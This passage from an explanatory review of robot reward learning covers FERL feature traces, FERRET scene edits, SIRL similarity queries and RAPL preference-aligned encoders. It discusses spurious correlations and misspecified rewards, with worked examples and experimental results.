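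### How far optimisation takes the robot from the data

The KL divergence between the training data and the optimised policy's behaviour can be estimated without the true reward. Tien and colleagues took 50 trajectories from each source, split them into single states with their actions, and trained a classifier to tell the two sources apart. If $p$ and $q$ are the distributions of the training data and the policy, a well-trained classifier's output before the final logistic function approximates $\log(p/q)$. A state nine times as common in the training data as under the policy would get $\log 9$, or about 2.2. Averaging this output over each source gives the divergence in both directions:

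$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = E_p\!\left[\log\frac{p}{q}\right] - E_q\!\left[\log\frac{p}{q}\right].$$

In Feeding, the estimate was 4.7 when the reward had all the relevant inputs and 45.7 when the food inputs were missing. The robot that spilled the food had moved much further from the data.

A high value shows that the robot is relying on the reward where no data support it. The reward may still be correct there, since any successful policy will differ from training data that consist largely of random actions. A low value does not prove safety. In Reacher with the largest data set, the estimate was slightly lower with noisy labels (6.7) than with perfect ones (7.4), although noise generally made the policies worse. If the two sources barely overlap, the classifier can separate them almost perfectly, and the estimate then depends heavily on how extreme the classifier's outputs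 are.

### What can be checked without the true reward or a trained policy

Outside a benchmark, nobody can supply the true reward as a formula, but a person can usually still judge a trajectory. Training a policy costs computing time in simulation and may be dangerous on a physical robot. The checks differ in which of these they need:

| Check | True reward needed? | Trained policy needed? | Main blind spot |
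|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | No, only a person's answers | No | Correlations shared by training and test data |
| Saliency map | No | No | Inputs with small gradients and large ranges |
| Reversed pairs and hand-made inputs | No, only a person's judgement | No | Correlations that nobody suspects |
| EPIC and related distances | Yes, or a trusted substitute | No | Moves outside the coverage distribution |
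| Divergence estimate | No | Yes | Errors on familiar states |
| Watching the policy in simulation | No | Yes | Errors that appear only in another setting |

When neither alternative is available, saliency maps and reversed pairs are most useful together, because a tester can use the map to choose which correlations to reverse. They would probably have caught the missing change of sign in the spoon example, since a tester who saw a constant gradient could have entered a position behind the head. The spinning arm would have been harder to predict from the reward's small gradient on speed.

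If a simulator exists, the most direct test is to train a policy in it and watch the result, which would have exposed the spinning arm at once. An engineer can also compare the learned reward of the new policy with that of the best demonstrations. In Reacher, the spinning policy scored so far above a policy that did the task properly that an engineer would have had reason to be suspicious even without access to the true reward.

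Good behaviour in simulation is weaker evidence about a learned reward than bad behaviour. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The robot correctly goes to A, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the robot goes to C, the state the person likes least.

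## Does it help to teach each feature separately?

A person who knows that the laptop matters can teach the robot that feature directly, before teaching it how much it matters. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to do this with a robot arm, and Bobu and colleagues extended it in 2022, in the paper that supplied the cup and laptop example. The method, known as FERL, relies on a new kind of human input. It could not help without this input, because training in two stages on the same comparisons leaves the same error as training in one.

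With expert teachers, FERL learned better rewards than a neural network that learned features and reward together from demonstrations. But the separately taught features also picked up spurious correlations. One kind arises when two objects are always side by side, and no movement of the robot's arm can remove that correlation.

### Feature traces

A *feature trace* is a sequence of states along which the feature steadily decreases. To teach the laptop feature, the person places the gripper above the laptop, where the feature is highest, and guides the arm away until the distance seems safe. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights. They never have to give the feature a numerical value, which people are unreliable at doing.

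For example, a short trace might have four states, with the gripper 0, 10, 20 and 30 centimetres from the laptop. The true laptop feature has the values 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, but the robot receives only their order. Each earlier state should have a higher value than each later one, which gives six ordered pairs. A trace of $m$ states gives $m(m-1)/2$ pairs.

The order within each trace says nothing about how one trace compares with another. Bobu and colleagues therefore assume that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. Any two traces then yield two ties, one between their starting states and one between their final states:

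| Traces | States in each | Ordered pairs | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| 10 | 31 | 4,650 | 90 |

The last row is close to the real experiments, in which a trace averaged 31 states according to the 2022 paper and 39 according to the earlier one. So ten arm movements produce several thousand comparisons. These overlap heavily, like the comparisons that Tien and colleagues built from 324 trajectories, so they carry less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. But each one compares two single states on one feature, whereas a preference between trajectories concerns only the total reward.

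The feature itself is a neural network with two layers of 64 units. The Bradley-Terry model, applied to feature values instead of rewards, gives the probability $P(s \succ s')$ that state $s$ has a higher value than state $s'$. The loss adds up the ordered pairs and the ties:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{ordered}} \log P(s \succ s') \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log P(s \succ s') + \log P(s' \succ s)\big].$$

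An ordered pair adds less to the loss when the earlier state has the higher value. A tie adds the least, 1.39, when its two values are equal, and adds 1.63 when they differ by 1. Bobu and colleagues found that training could settle on features whose starting values differed widely between traces, because ordered pairs far outnumber ties. They corrected this by repeating each tie five times and setting $\lambda$ to 10.

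Some features don't fit the assumption about starts and ends. For example, one feature has the arm avoid two objects and, to a lesser extent, the space between them. A trace that begins between the objects starts at an intermediate value, so the person may state that value as a percentage of the feature's range.

Traces can distinguish clearance from position along the table, which the demonstrations in the earlier laptop example could not. Suppose the person gives one trace to the right and another to the left. A feature that falls as the gripper moves right orders the first trace correctly but the second backwards. Only a feature like distance orders both correctly. Because of the ties, the feature should also have the same value 30 centimetres to the left as 30 centimetres to the right.

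Bobu and colleagues point out that traces have a further advantage because they start in states above the laptop, which good demonstrations avoid. Without traces, a robot may reach those states only when it optimises a faulty reward.

### From a feature to a reward

FERL adds the finished feature to the robot's list and learns a weighted sum of the listed features. It can do this before the robot starts work or during it.

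In the offline version, the robot starts with no features. The person teaches them one at a time, then gives a few demonstrations of the whole task. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning then fits one weight per feature, so if the person taught three features, it fits only three weights.

In the online version, the robot already has some features and carries out a task with its current reward. If the person dislikes what it does, they push the arm. The algorithm first estimates whether the known features can explain the push. It computes the smallest push $a^*$ that would have changed the known features by the same amount as the actual push $a$, and takes as its confidence

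$$\hat\beta \propto \frac{1}{\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert a^*\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose the robot knows only its height above the table, and the person pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop. The height stays the same, so not pushing at all would have had the same effect on the known features. The denominator is therefore large and the confidence is low. If the confidence is below a fixed threshold, the robot stops and requests traces for a new feature.

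The new feature starts with a weight of zero. The algorithm then returns to the push that it could not explain. It extends the push to a full corrected trajectory $\tau_H$ and compares that with the planned trajectory $\tau$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\tau_H) - \Phi(\tau)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is a trajectory's feature total and $\alpha$ the step size. If the laptop feature totals 2.0 on the planned path and 0.5 on the corrected one, a step size of 1 changes its weight from 0 to −1.5. The researchers updated only the weight of the feature that changed most, because earlier work had shown that people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. This also limits a problem familiar from joint learning, where a single push away from the laptop changes the arm's posture and path length as well.

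### How well the features match

Bobu and colleagues first tested the features alone, with an expert guiding a physical seven-joint arm. Besides the laptop feature, they taught the gripper's height above the table, the cup's tilt, the distance from a person (weighted more heavily in front of them than at their side), and the space between two objects. A sixth test put the laptop somewhere it had not been in training, so the training traces used several laptop positions.

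The researchers compared each learned feature with the true one on 10,000 states drawn from everywhere the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace. Ten traces were enough for most features to match closely, and four were enough for the table and the laptop. The feature for two objects had roughly the right shape but lacked detail. The detail appeared when the researchers reduced the feature's input from 27 numbers to the nine it needed, which gave the positions of the gripper and the two objects. They attribute the difference to spurious correlations among the extra inputs.

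### Comparison with joint learning

The joint learner used deep maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with a network of two layers of 128 units. The researchers tried to make the contest fair by choosing varied and informative demonstrations, and by giving the joint learner more states to learn from:

| Setting | FERL, at most | Joint learning, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Online, one feature missing | 10 traces (about 310 states) and a push | 10 demonstrations (about 610 states) |
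| Offline, one feature | 10 traces and 1 demonstration (about 370) | 10 demonstrations (about 640) |
| Offline, two features | 20 traces and 2 demonstrations (about 750) | 20 demonstrations (about 1,280) |
| Offline, three features | 30 traces and 3 demonstrations (about 1,120) | 30 demonstrations (about 1,920) |

In each of the three online tasks, the true reward gave equal weight to a known feature and a missing one, and no weight to a distractor, the tilt of the cup. The missing feature was distance from the laptop, height above the table or distance from the person. The joint learner also received the known features, so it had to learn only the missing one.

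FERL's rewards were closer to the true reward than the joint learner's with every amount of data. FERL's error fell as the number of traces grew. The joint learner's error did not consistently fall, and it depended heavily on the particular demonstrations it received, which suggests overfitting. The joint learner's reward reflected roughly where the laptop or the person was, but traded off the two relevant features badly.

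Errors in states that a robot never visits may do no harm, so Bobu and colleagues also computed the best trajectory under each learned reward for 100 random start-goal pairs. FERL's trajectories scored significantly better under the true reward. In a reverse test added in the 2022 paper, FERL's rewards assigned higher probability to trajectories that were optimal under the true reward.

The offline results were more mixed. When the reward depended only on height above the table, joint learning eventually did as well as FERL. For rewards with two or three features, FERL came closer to the true reward. Its trajectories were not significantly better across all three tasks together, and the difference became significant only after the researchers left out the one-feature task. This fits their expectation that separate teaching helps with complex rewards, but an analysis chosen after seeing the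 first result is weaker evidence than a planned one.

One control suggests that the content of the features matters, not just their separation from the reward. The researchers froze up to ten networks with random weights, used their outputs as features, and learned only a weighted sum of them. This method consistently did worse than the deep joint learner. A short list of features makes the weights of the sum easy to learn, but it helps little if the features don't describe what the person cares about.

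### Teaching by novices

Experts know how the algorithm works and which traces it needs. To test teachers without this knowledge, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people from a university campus, all with a technical background. Because of the Covid-19 pandemic, the participants worked online and dragged a simulated arm with a mouse.

The novices watched an instruction video, practised on one feature, and saw a picture of what the robot had learned from them. They then taught three features, with ten traces for each. The features they taught were far closer to the experts' features than to untrained networks. The difference between novices and experts was not statistically significant, though the researchers say this does not make the two equal. The novices generally believed the robot had learned the right thing. Several knew which traces they wanted to give but found the mouse frustrating.

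The researchers then built rewards from the novices' features. FERL still clearly beat joint learning in the online setting, where only one feature was missing. It had no reliable advantage offline, where the reward combined up to three noisy features.

In both comparisons, the joint learner used an expert's demonstrations on the physical robot, while FERL used novices' traces from a simulator and an expert's pushes or demonstrations to set the weights. This makes the online result more impressive and the offline result harder to interpret. The study therefore cannot show whether novices would do better with traces or with demonstrations.

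The participants were also told which feature to teach and shown what it looked like. In a home, people would have to work out for themselves what bothered them about the robot's behaviour.

### An outside test

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) compared FERL with their own method, which learns a reward directly from the state. A simulated person taught a real six-jointed arm to reach a goal while either staying close to the table, avoiding a laptop or holding a cup upright. Each task had two features, the distance to the goal and one other.

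Each method received one demonstration and 19 corrections. FERL also received ten traces for every missing feature, which did not count towards the 20 inputs. The researchers measured *regret*, the difference in true reward between the ideal trajectory and the one the robot chose:

| Features given to the robot | Result |
|---|---|
| Both | FERL did equally well on the table task and better on the other two |
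| Distance to the goal only | The direct method had lower regret on all three tasks |
| Neither | The direct method had lower regret on all three tasks |

This result weakens the case for FERL, which was designed to handle missing features. Both studies, however, were run by developers of one of the competing methods, and they differ in other ways. Mehta and Losey's joint learner used demonstrations and corrections, whereas the one FERL had beaten used only demonstrations. Mehta and Losey also measured regret on the task being taught, which is little guide to a reward's accuracy elsewhere, while Bobu and colleagues measured accuracy across the arm's whole reach. A jointly learned reward may well be good enough for the task at hand and still fail when the laptop moves. The experiment does at least show that teaching features separately doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

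### Spurious correlations inside a taught feature

A feature trace can contain spurious correlations, just as a demonstration can. As the gripper moves away from the laptop, the elbow may also drop and the wrist may turn. Anything that changes steadily along a trace predicts the order of its states, so the network could learn elbow height or wrist angle instead of distance from the laptop.

The more numbers the state contains, the more of these explanations there are. In its fullest form, the state had 97 numbers:

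- 7 joint angles
- 21 coordinates for the positions of the joints
- 6 coordinates for the positions of two objects
- 63 entries for the orientations of the joints

The joint angles and object coordinates would have been enough, since geometry determines the rest. With enough data, the network could have learned that geometry. Supplying the positions and orientations directly improved the features and reduced the number of traces needed, but it also made the input highly redundant. Bobu and colleagues report that with all 97 numbers, the feature network frequently picked up spurious correlations, which made the feature less accurate in new states.

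A rough calculation shows how easily irrelevant inputs can predict the order by coincidence when there are so few traces. If each irrelevant input changes steadily along every trace and is as likely to rise as to fall, the chance that it changes in the same direction along all four traces is one in eight. About a dozen of 97 such inputs would therefore predict the order perfectly by accident. With ten traces, the chance for each input falls to one in 512. Real inputs are not independent of one another, and a network can combine them, so the actual problem is harder.

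More varied traces would help, but the researchers wanted to spare the teacher the extra work, so they cut the state to 36 numbers, the 27 coordinates and nine entries for the gripper's orientation. Even then, training on positions and orientation together was surprisingly difficult. The remaining correlations did little damage to four of the six features but considerably worsened the other two, distance from the person and distance from a laptop in a new place.

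Each feature in the experiments depended on either positions or orientation, so the researchers split the state into those two parts. Training on only the relevant part gave lower errors than training on all 36 numbers, for every feature and every number of traces. The main results reported above come from this favourable setup, in which someone had already chosen the relevant part for each feature.

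To automate the choice, Bobu and colleagues trained one network on each part for ten passes through half of the traces, then computed each network's loss on the other half. They kept the part with the lower loss and trained on all the traces. This method picked the right part in about 85 per cent of experiments and, on average, repaired the two damaged features. The results also varied more, because choosing the wrong part made the feature worse than making no choice.

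Like any held-out test, this one can miss a correlation that appears in all the traces. The researchers call the procedure imperfect and suggest methods from causal learning as a better solution.

These experiments also use inputs much simpler than camera images. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021), a related paper, proposes handling larger inputs in two steps. The concept is first learned from a small set of numbers that is available only in training. This simpler version then labels as many high-dimensional observations as the final network needs, without further human effort. The person answers fewer questions, but any mistake in the simpler version passes into the labels.

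### When two objects stand together

Guiding the arm left as well as right distinguishes between distance from the laptop and position along the table. But it can't distinguish the laptop from a vase standing on top of it, because every trace that leads away from one also leads away from the other.

*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when an object later moves. A FERL feature is a function of the arm's position and the positions of all objects, but the traces don't show which object it belongs to. If the laptop moves to a place it never occupied in training, the feature may remain tied to its old position. When the person then pushes the arm away from the laptop, FERL infers that a feature is missing and requests traces for a new one. Lourenço and colleagues warn that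 adding a feature every time makes the representation grow without limit and can itself introduce spurious correlations.

They instead check whether an old feature would explain the push if it had moved with the object. The algorithm shifts the planned and corrected paths back to where the object used to stand and computes the features there. In a simulated example with a laptop and a vase, both features were zero along both paths at the laptop's new position. After the shift, the laptop feature totalled 20.13 on the planned path and 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature remained at zero. The laptop feature could therefore explain the push, so the robot moved that feature to the laptop's new position.

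The demonstration involved only two objects. The method assumes that each push concerns one feature, and it works only after the robot has started to do the wrong thing and someone has intervened.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, address the ambiguity during teaching. In their method, FERRET, the person can change the scene instead of the robot's motion. The robot replays the same movement while the person moves an object until the movement becomes acceptable. The arm's path, posture and speed are the same before and after the edit, so none of them can explain why the movement became acceptable.

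Simplifying the algebra from the laptop example shows what this adds. Let $p$ be the gripper's closeness to the laptop, $q$ its closeness to a cup beside the laptop, and $\phi = ap + bq$ the learned feature. Guiding the arm away reduces $p$ and $q$ by roughly the same amount, so training raises $a$ and $b$ together. If the person moves only the laptop, $p$ changes and $q$ does not, so raising $a$ lowers the loss but raising $b$ does not.

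The input to the network also matters. FERL receives the scene as a single list of coordinates. FERRET's *relational model* describes each object by its position relative to the gripper, its type (such as laptop or cup), and attributes such as whether it is open or hot. The same small network $g$ scores the description $r_o$ of every object $o$, and a smooth version of the maximum combines the scores:

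$$\phi = \text{softplus}\Big(\tau \log \sum_{o} \exp\big(g(r_o)/\tau\big)\Big).$$

Here $\tau$ is a constant that controls how closely the sum approximates a maximum, and softplus is a function that keeps the result positive. Because the positions are relative, moving the laptop 10 centimetres to the left changes the laptop's description in the same way as moving the gripper 10 centimetres to the right. The researchers also tested two *graph models*, networks that receive the objects and their corners as connected points and must learn the useful relations themselves.

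With a laptop alone on the table, all the models learned the feature when the arm moved, though one graph model needed more traces. When the laptop moved, only the relational model learned the feature about as well. FERL's feature covered a small region directly above the laptop, and the graph models marked far too wide an area as dangerous.

The harder test placed a cup, which the arm had no reason to avoid, next to the laptop. No model trained on arm movements learned that the feature depended on the laptop. Even after the laptop had moved, they all assigned high values to the area where it and the cup had originally stood. When trained on scene edits, the relational model learned a feature close to the true one. The graph models again assigned high values to too wide an area, and FERL did not connect the feature with the laptop.

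The edits supplied the missing information, but only one of the four models used it well. That model had hand-designed inputs, including the distance to each object and a label for its type. Designing inputs by hand brings back some of the engineering that feature learning was meant to avoid, although the same list of relations can be reused for many preferences.

Ngui and colleagues collect traces in extended reality, where the robot and the objects are virtual and a bad position causes no damage. The evidence for FERRET is preliminary. They produced all the traces themselves and ran each condition with five random seeds. They measured the accuracy of the learned feature but did not learn a reward from it or test a robot's behaviour. They leave a user study to future work, so nobody yet knows whether people would think of moving the laptop when the robot annoys them.

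### Features that matter only sometimes

People often want a robot to avoid something only under certain conditions. For example, a robot can safely carry a closed cup over a laptop, but not an open one. Ngui and colleagues taught this distinction by adding traces in which the cup was closed and the feature should stay constant. FERL receives no information about the lid and learned the same feature for open and closed cups. The graph models did best, with almost no error for the closed cup, although they had been the weaker models in the position tests.

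*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) starts from features the robot already has and teaches it how the context changes each one. The person sees two states and says in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the laptop. If the gripper is equally close to the laptop in both, the robot respects this feature better when it holds an empty mug than when it holds a full one. The person can also call the states equivalent. When a stove is off, for example, any two positions are equivalent for the feature "distance from the stove". The loss again combines ordered pairs and ties.

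In simulation, the researchers compared teaching each feature separately with learning a representation jointly from preferences on up to 50 training tasks. They first trained each method's representation with 100 questions. Teaching features separately then took about a tenth as many preference questions to reach the same accuracy on new rewards, and it was up to 15 per cent more accurate with only five to ten questions. In one of the two experiments, the context affected a single feature, and the person had to know which one. In an in-person study, 12 people successfully taught their own preferences.

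All these methods require a person to identify the feature and have some way to show it. Bobu and colleagues expect this to be difficult for something as abstract as comfort, and cumbersome for strict limits, where a feature jumps from one value to another. One way to avoid demonstrating features is to use language. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken corrections to choose features, then demonstrations to set their weights. Another option is to ask people which behaviours seem alike, so that they don't have to name a feature.

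## Can a robot learn which features matter without anyone naming them?

Feature traces require a person who can identify a feature and demonstrate it. But people can often tell that two movements are alike without being able to say why. Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning (SIRL) uses these judgements to teach a robot its whole representation at once. Bobu and colleagues start from the observation that a person's preferences change more often than the features behind them. One day the person wants the robot to carry a favourite mug low over the table so that it won't break if it slips. Another day, steam from a meal disturbs the robot's vision, and the arm should stay high to avoid collisions. Height matters both times, although its weight has reversed.

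### The two most alike

The person watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most similar. Bobu and colleagues chose this form because people are better at relative judgements than at deciding whether two things are similar in absolute terms. A neural network $\phi$ turns each complete trajectory into a short list of numbers, six in the simulations, and the distance between two trajectories is

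$$d(A,B) = \lVert \phi(A) - \phi(B) \rVert^2.$$

If the person picks $A$ and $B$ and leaves out $C$, the loss is

$$L = \max\{d(A,B) - d(A,C) + \alpha,\ 0\} + \max\{d(A,B) - d(B,C) + \alpha,\ 0\}.$$

This *triplet loss* is zero once $A$ and $B$ are closer to each other than either is to $C$, by at least the margin $\alpha$.

Suppose three paths pass the laptop, with clearance $x$ and position along the table $z$. Path $A$ has $x=2$ and $z=0$, path $B$ has $x=2$ and $z=3$, and path $C$ has $x=0$ and $z=0$. Someone who worries about spills picks $A$ and $B$ as the most similar pair. Suppose also that the network's two outputs are $x$ and $bz$, and that training can change only $b$. With $b=1$, the squared distances are 9 between $A$ and $B$, 4 between $A$ and $C$, and 13 between $B$ and $C$. With a margin of 1, the loss is 6, all of it from the first term. Training lowers $b$ to about 0.58,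 where the loss reaches zero.

Position along the table therefore keeps some influence, because the loss requires the similar pair only to be closer, not identical. A question with a starker contrast reduces this influence further. If $A$ and $B$ were 10 units apart in position instead of 3, $b$ would have to fall to about 0.17.

### From representation to reward

The robot then freezes $\phi$ and asks a particular person for ordinary comparisons. It uses these comparisons and the Bradley-Terry loss to train new network layers on top of $\phi$ that compute the reward. The reward scores a complete trajectory, so the robot can use it to choose among candidate paths when planning.

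A small $b$ helps even though it is not zero. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the two outputs, and the preferred path in every comparison again has three extra units of $z$ for each extra unit of $x$. Gradient descent gives the second output $3b$ times the weight of the first. Since that output is itself $bz$, position counts $3b^2$ times as much as clearance:

| $b$ | Weight on position for each unit of weight on clearance | Score difference with the laptop moved ($d_x=1$, $d_z=-3$) |
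|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −8 |
| 0.58 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.7 |

In the last row the reward ranks the new pair correctly, although no preference comparison contradicted the old correlation.

### Two simulated worlds

Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL in two simulations where they knew the causal features. The first was a 5-by-5 grid with two obstacles and a laptop. Each trajectory consisted of 19 numbers, which described nine positions from one corner to the opposite one and a final angle. The simulated person cared about the distances to the three objects and the size of the angle. The second simulation was the robot arm, with 2,037 numbers per trajectory. Its four causal features were the gripper's height, the tilt of what it carried, its distance from a laptop and its distance from a person.

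To answer a similarity question, the simulated person computed the four true features of each trajectory and picked the closest two. The researchers compared five ways to train a representation:

| Method | What trains the representation |
|---|---|
| SIRL | Similarity questions |
| Variational autoencoder | The trajectories alone, without human answers |
| Single-user preferences | Comparisons by one person who weighs all four features equally |
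| Multi-user preferences | Comparisons by 10 or 50 people with different weights, with some layers in common |
| Random | Nothing; the network keeps its random starting values |

A variational autoencoder compresses each trajectory into a few numbers and is trained to reconstruct the trajectory from them. It keeps whatever information helps the reconstruction, whether or not a person cares about it. The methods that used human answers all received the same number of answers, between 100 and 1,000.

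The researchers tested each representation in two ways. First, they froze it and fitted a linear formula to predict the four true features from its outputs. The prediction error on held-out trajectories shows how much relevant information the representation keeps in an accessible form. Second, they drew 20 new sets of weights on the four features, trained a reward for each set on 10 to 190 comparisons, and measured each reward's accuracy on held-out pairs.

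In the grid world, SIRL's representation predicted the true features best, and going beyond 100 answers made little difference to the accuracy of the rewards. For the arm, however, 100 answers were too few. SIRL's rewards did no better than chance because the representation was frozen before it had learned anything useful, and the reward layers could not fix it. With 1,000 answers, SIRL beat every alternative on both measures in both worlds. Bobu and colleagues later replotted the arm data in a review and concluded that, in general, a representation trained with too little supervision learns the wrong structure and does harm.

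Training the network as an autoencoder before asking any similarity questions improved the learned rewards in the grid world but worsened them in the arm task. Bobu and colleagues suggest that reconstruction is not a useful starting point for the arm task's input, which is large and has highly correlated parts.

### Why a random representation often won

Surprisingly, a random representation often did better than one trained on preferences. In the grid world, for example, a representation trained on 50 people's preferences predicted the true features worse than random values did. Training on 10 people's preferences worked better. The researchers point to a trade-off between the number of people and the number of answers from each, since a fixed budget of 1,000 answers provides 100 per person with 10 people but only 20 per person with 50.

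The single-user case has a different weakness. Someone who weighs four features equally gives the same score to a path with 3 units of clearance and 1 of height as to a path with 1 of clearance and 3 of height. A network can predict this person's answers from the sum of the features alone, so it may merge them into one number from which the separate features can't be recovered. Six random outputs mix the inputs arbitrarily but can preserve several independent pieces of information. In the laptop example, the learner could usually recover both $x$ and $z$ from two random combinations of them, but not from the single feature $x+3z$.

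For the second measure, the researchers found that all the methods except SIRL did better if training on the new rewards could also change the representation, so they allowed this. The random representation then amounted to a fresh network that learned features and reward jointly from the new person's comparisons. The jointly trained representations it was compared with had already been trained on other people's comparisons. The result therefore shows that features from one round of joint learning can hinder the next, not that joint learning is worse than no learning.

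Bobu and colleagues attribute the handicap to features that correlate with the training data but are not causal. This is plausible, but lost information or too few answers per person could produce the same pattern, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. It also did not change the correlations between training and test, because both sets of trajectories came from the same collection, which the researchers made for the arm by bending shortest paths at random. This collection was more varied than the recordings of a noisy expert in Tien and colleagues' study. But the experiment measured held-out accuracy, which had also looked very good for the spinning arm, and nobody optimised SIRL's rewards to see what the robot would do.

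### Ten people and a thousand answers

For a study with real users, Bobu and colleagues simplified the arm task to two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. They recruited 10 people aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background. Each person answered 100 similarity questions, each about three animated trajectories. The researchers then gave each person a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that made it safer for the robot to stay high, and collected 100 preference comparisons.

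They trained one representation on all 1,000 similarity answers and compared it with a random one, the best realistic competitor in the simulations. SIRL's representation was about twice as predictive of the two true features. Its rewards were also more accurate on held-out answers, but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation:

| Source of the preference comparisons | p-value for SIRL's advantage in accuracy |
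|---|---|
| The same 10 people | 0.025 |
| Each person in turn, with that person's similarity answers left out | 0.043 |
| Simulated people | below 0.001 |

A household would probably give up if it had to answer 1,000 similarity questions before its robot could learn anything. But in the middle row, a representation built from nine people's answers worked about as well for the tenth. A crowd might therefore answer the similarity questions, so each owner would only need to make the comparisons that set the weights.

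Part of the shortfall came from the interface. Participants watched three-dimensional movements on a flat screen, and some said their judgments of similarity depended on the viewpoint. The interface also showed the path of each movement as a line, which made comparison easier but may have drawn attention to the shape of the path.

A more serious doubt is whether similarity judgements are free of preference, as claimed. Suppose path $A$ is high and far from the laptop, $B$ is low and far from it, and $C$ is high and close to it. $A$ and $B$ agree on distance from the laptop, while $A$ and $C$ agree on height. Someone who fears a spill will probably pair $A$ with $B$, and someone who fears smoke near the table will probably pair $A$ with $C$. Neither answer is wrong, but each reflects what the person currently cares about. Some participants reported difficulty trading off the two features.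 SIRL also did slightly better for the six people whose scenarios involved both features, which the researchers take as a hint that the representation had entangled the two.

They add that telling participants which two features mattered partly created the similarity judgements the study measured. People with a robot at home would have to rely on their own sense of similarity. One proposal for later work is to use the current representation to choose the three trajectories, so that fewer features change at once and the question is easier to answer. This would be closer to teaching one feature at a time, still without naming it.

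### Starting from a pretrained view of the world

A camera image contains many more irrelevant details than a list of joint positions. To deal with this, researchers often use an *encoder*, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, which has already been trained on a large collection of images or videos. Tian, Xu and colleagues argue in *What Matters to You?* (2023) that such an encoder still has to learn what the user cares about. Their method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), uses preferences to adjust the encoder.

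They took ResNet-18, an image network trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, and replaced its final layer, which classifies the image, with a new layer of 32 outputs. Only this new layer changed during training. The user ranks three videos of the robot. If $i$ is best, $j$ second and $k$ worst, RAPL treats the ranking as a judgement that $i$ resembles $j$ more than it resembles $k$:

$$P = \frac{\exp(-d(i,j))}{\exp(-d(i,j)) + \exp(-d(i,k))}.$$

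SIRL is designed to keep preferences out of the similarity judgement, whereas RAPL defines similarity by preference, so two videos count as alike if the user likes them about equally.

The distance $d$ between two videos comes from *optimal transport*, which pairs the frames of one video with the frames of the other so that the total difference between the encoder's outputs for paired frames is as small as possible. Suppose the encoder outputs a single number per frame, and a good demonstration has frames at 0 and 1. If the robot's video has frames at 0.1 and 0.9, the average difference is 0.1. If the robot stalls and its frames are at 0.1 and 0.2, the best pairing has an average difference of 0.45. The order of the frames doesn't affect $d$, so a video played backwards would match equally well.

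The same calculation provides the reward. Each frame's reward is the negative of its share of the mismatch between the robot's attempt and the closest of 10 expert demonstrations. The maximum reward is zero, for a perfect match. A learned weighted sum has no such maximum, which is how a small weight on joint speed could make a spinning arm the best behaviour. Under RAPL, an error in the encoder can at most make a bad attempt look as good as a good demonstration.

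### What RAPL achieved in simulation

A simulated user with a known true reward supplied 150 rankings per task. In X-Magical, a simple two-dimensional simulator, a robot pushed objects to a goal. Policies trained on RAPL's reward succeeded in about 80 per cent of attempts when the user wanted the robot to avoid a forbidden zone, and in about 60 per cent when the user wanted two objects to move together. Policies trained on the true reward had similar success rates. A network trained on the same rankings to predict the reward directly from the image was competitive with RAPL in these simple scenes.

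It failed in a more realistic simulation of a robot arm pushing two objects together. Tian and colleagues also tried the optimal-transport reward with encoders that had received no preference feedback. R3M had learned from first-person videos with descriptions, and MVP had learned to fill in hidden parts of video frames. The table gives the rank correlation of each reward with the true one, averaged over 100 videos:

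| Reward | Correlation, two objects | Correlation, cluttered table | Success, two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | About 70% |
| Direct prediction from the same rankings | 0.38 | 0.26 | About 10% at most |
| Matching with the original ImageNet encoder | −0.09 | −0.02 | About 10% at most |
| Matching with R3M | 0.03 | −0.17 | About 10% at most |
| Matching with MVP | −0.10 | 0.08 | About 10% at most |
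| Matching with MVP, adapted to images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 | About 10% at most |

The policy for the true reward also succeeded about 70 per cent of the time. All policies received the exact state as input, so only the reward depended on images. The comparison therefore isolates the quality of the reward. RAPL still reached 45 per cent with 25 rankings. Direct prediction improved somewhat when the researchers doubled its data to 300 rankings, but stayed far behind.

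Maps of the image regions that contributed most to each encoder's output suggest a reason. RAPL relied on the objects and the goal area, while direct prediction relied heavily on the robot's arm and the background. With 300 rankings, direct prediction shifted only partly towards the objects.

On the cluttered table, the user wanted the robot to push the rectangular blocks together and leave the cubes alone, whatever their colours. RAPL's policy succeeded about 65 per cent of the time, and none of the alternatives succeeded much more than 10 per cent of the time. But Tian and colleagues describe colour as a distractor, not as something that accompanied good behaviour in the training videos. The test therefore shows that RAPL can ignore an irrelevant property, which is easier than ignoring one that is correlated with good behaviour.

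Switching robots comes closer to testing the reward under distribution shift. The researchers trained the reward on videos of a Franka arm, then used it without further training on a Kuka arm. A reward that depended on the first arm's appearance should fail on the second. The correlation between RAPL's reward and the true reward fell to 0.47, but the policy trained on RAPL's reward still did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

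### Twenty rankings from a person

*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extends the work to a physical arm and a human judge. The arm already had a policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task, but it often did the task in a way the user disliked, such as gripping a cup by the inside, squeezing the middle of a bag of crisps, or picking up a fork by the tines.

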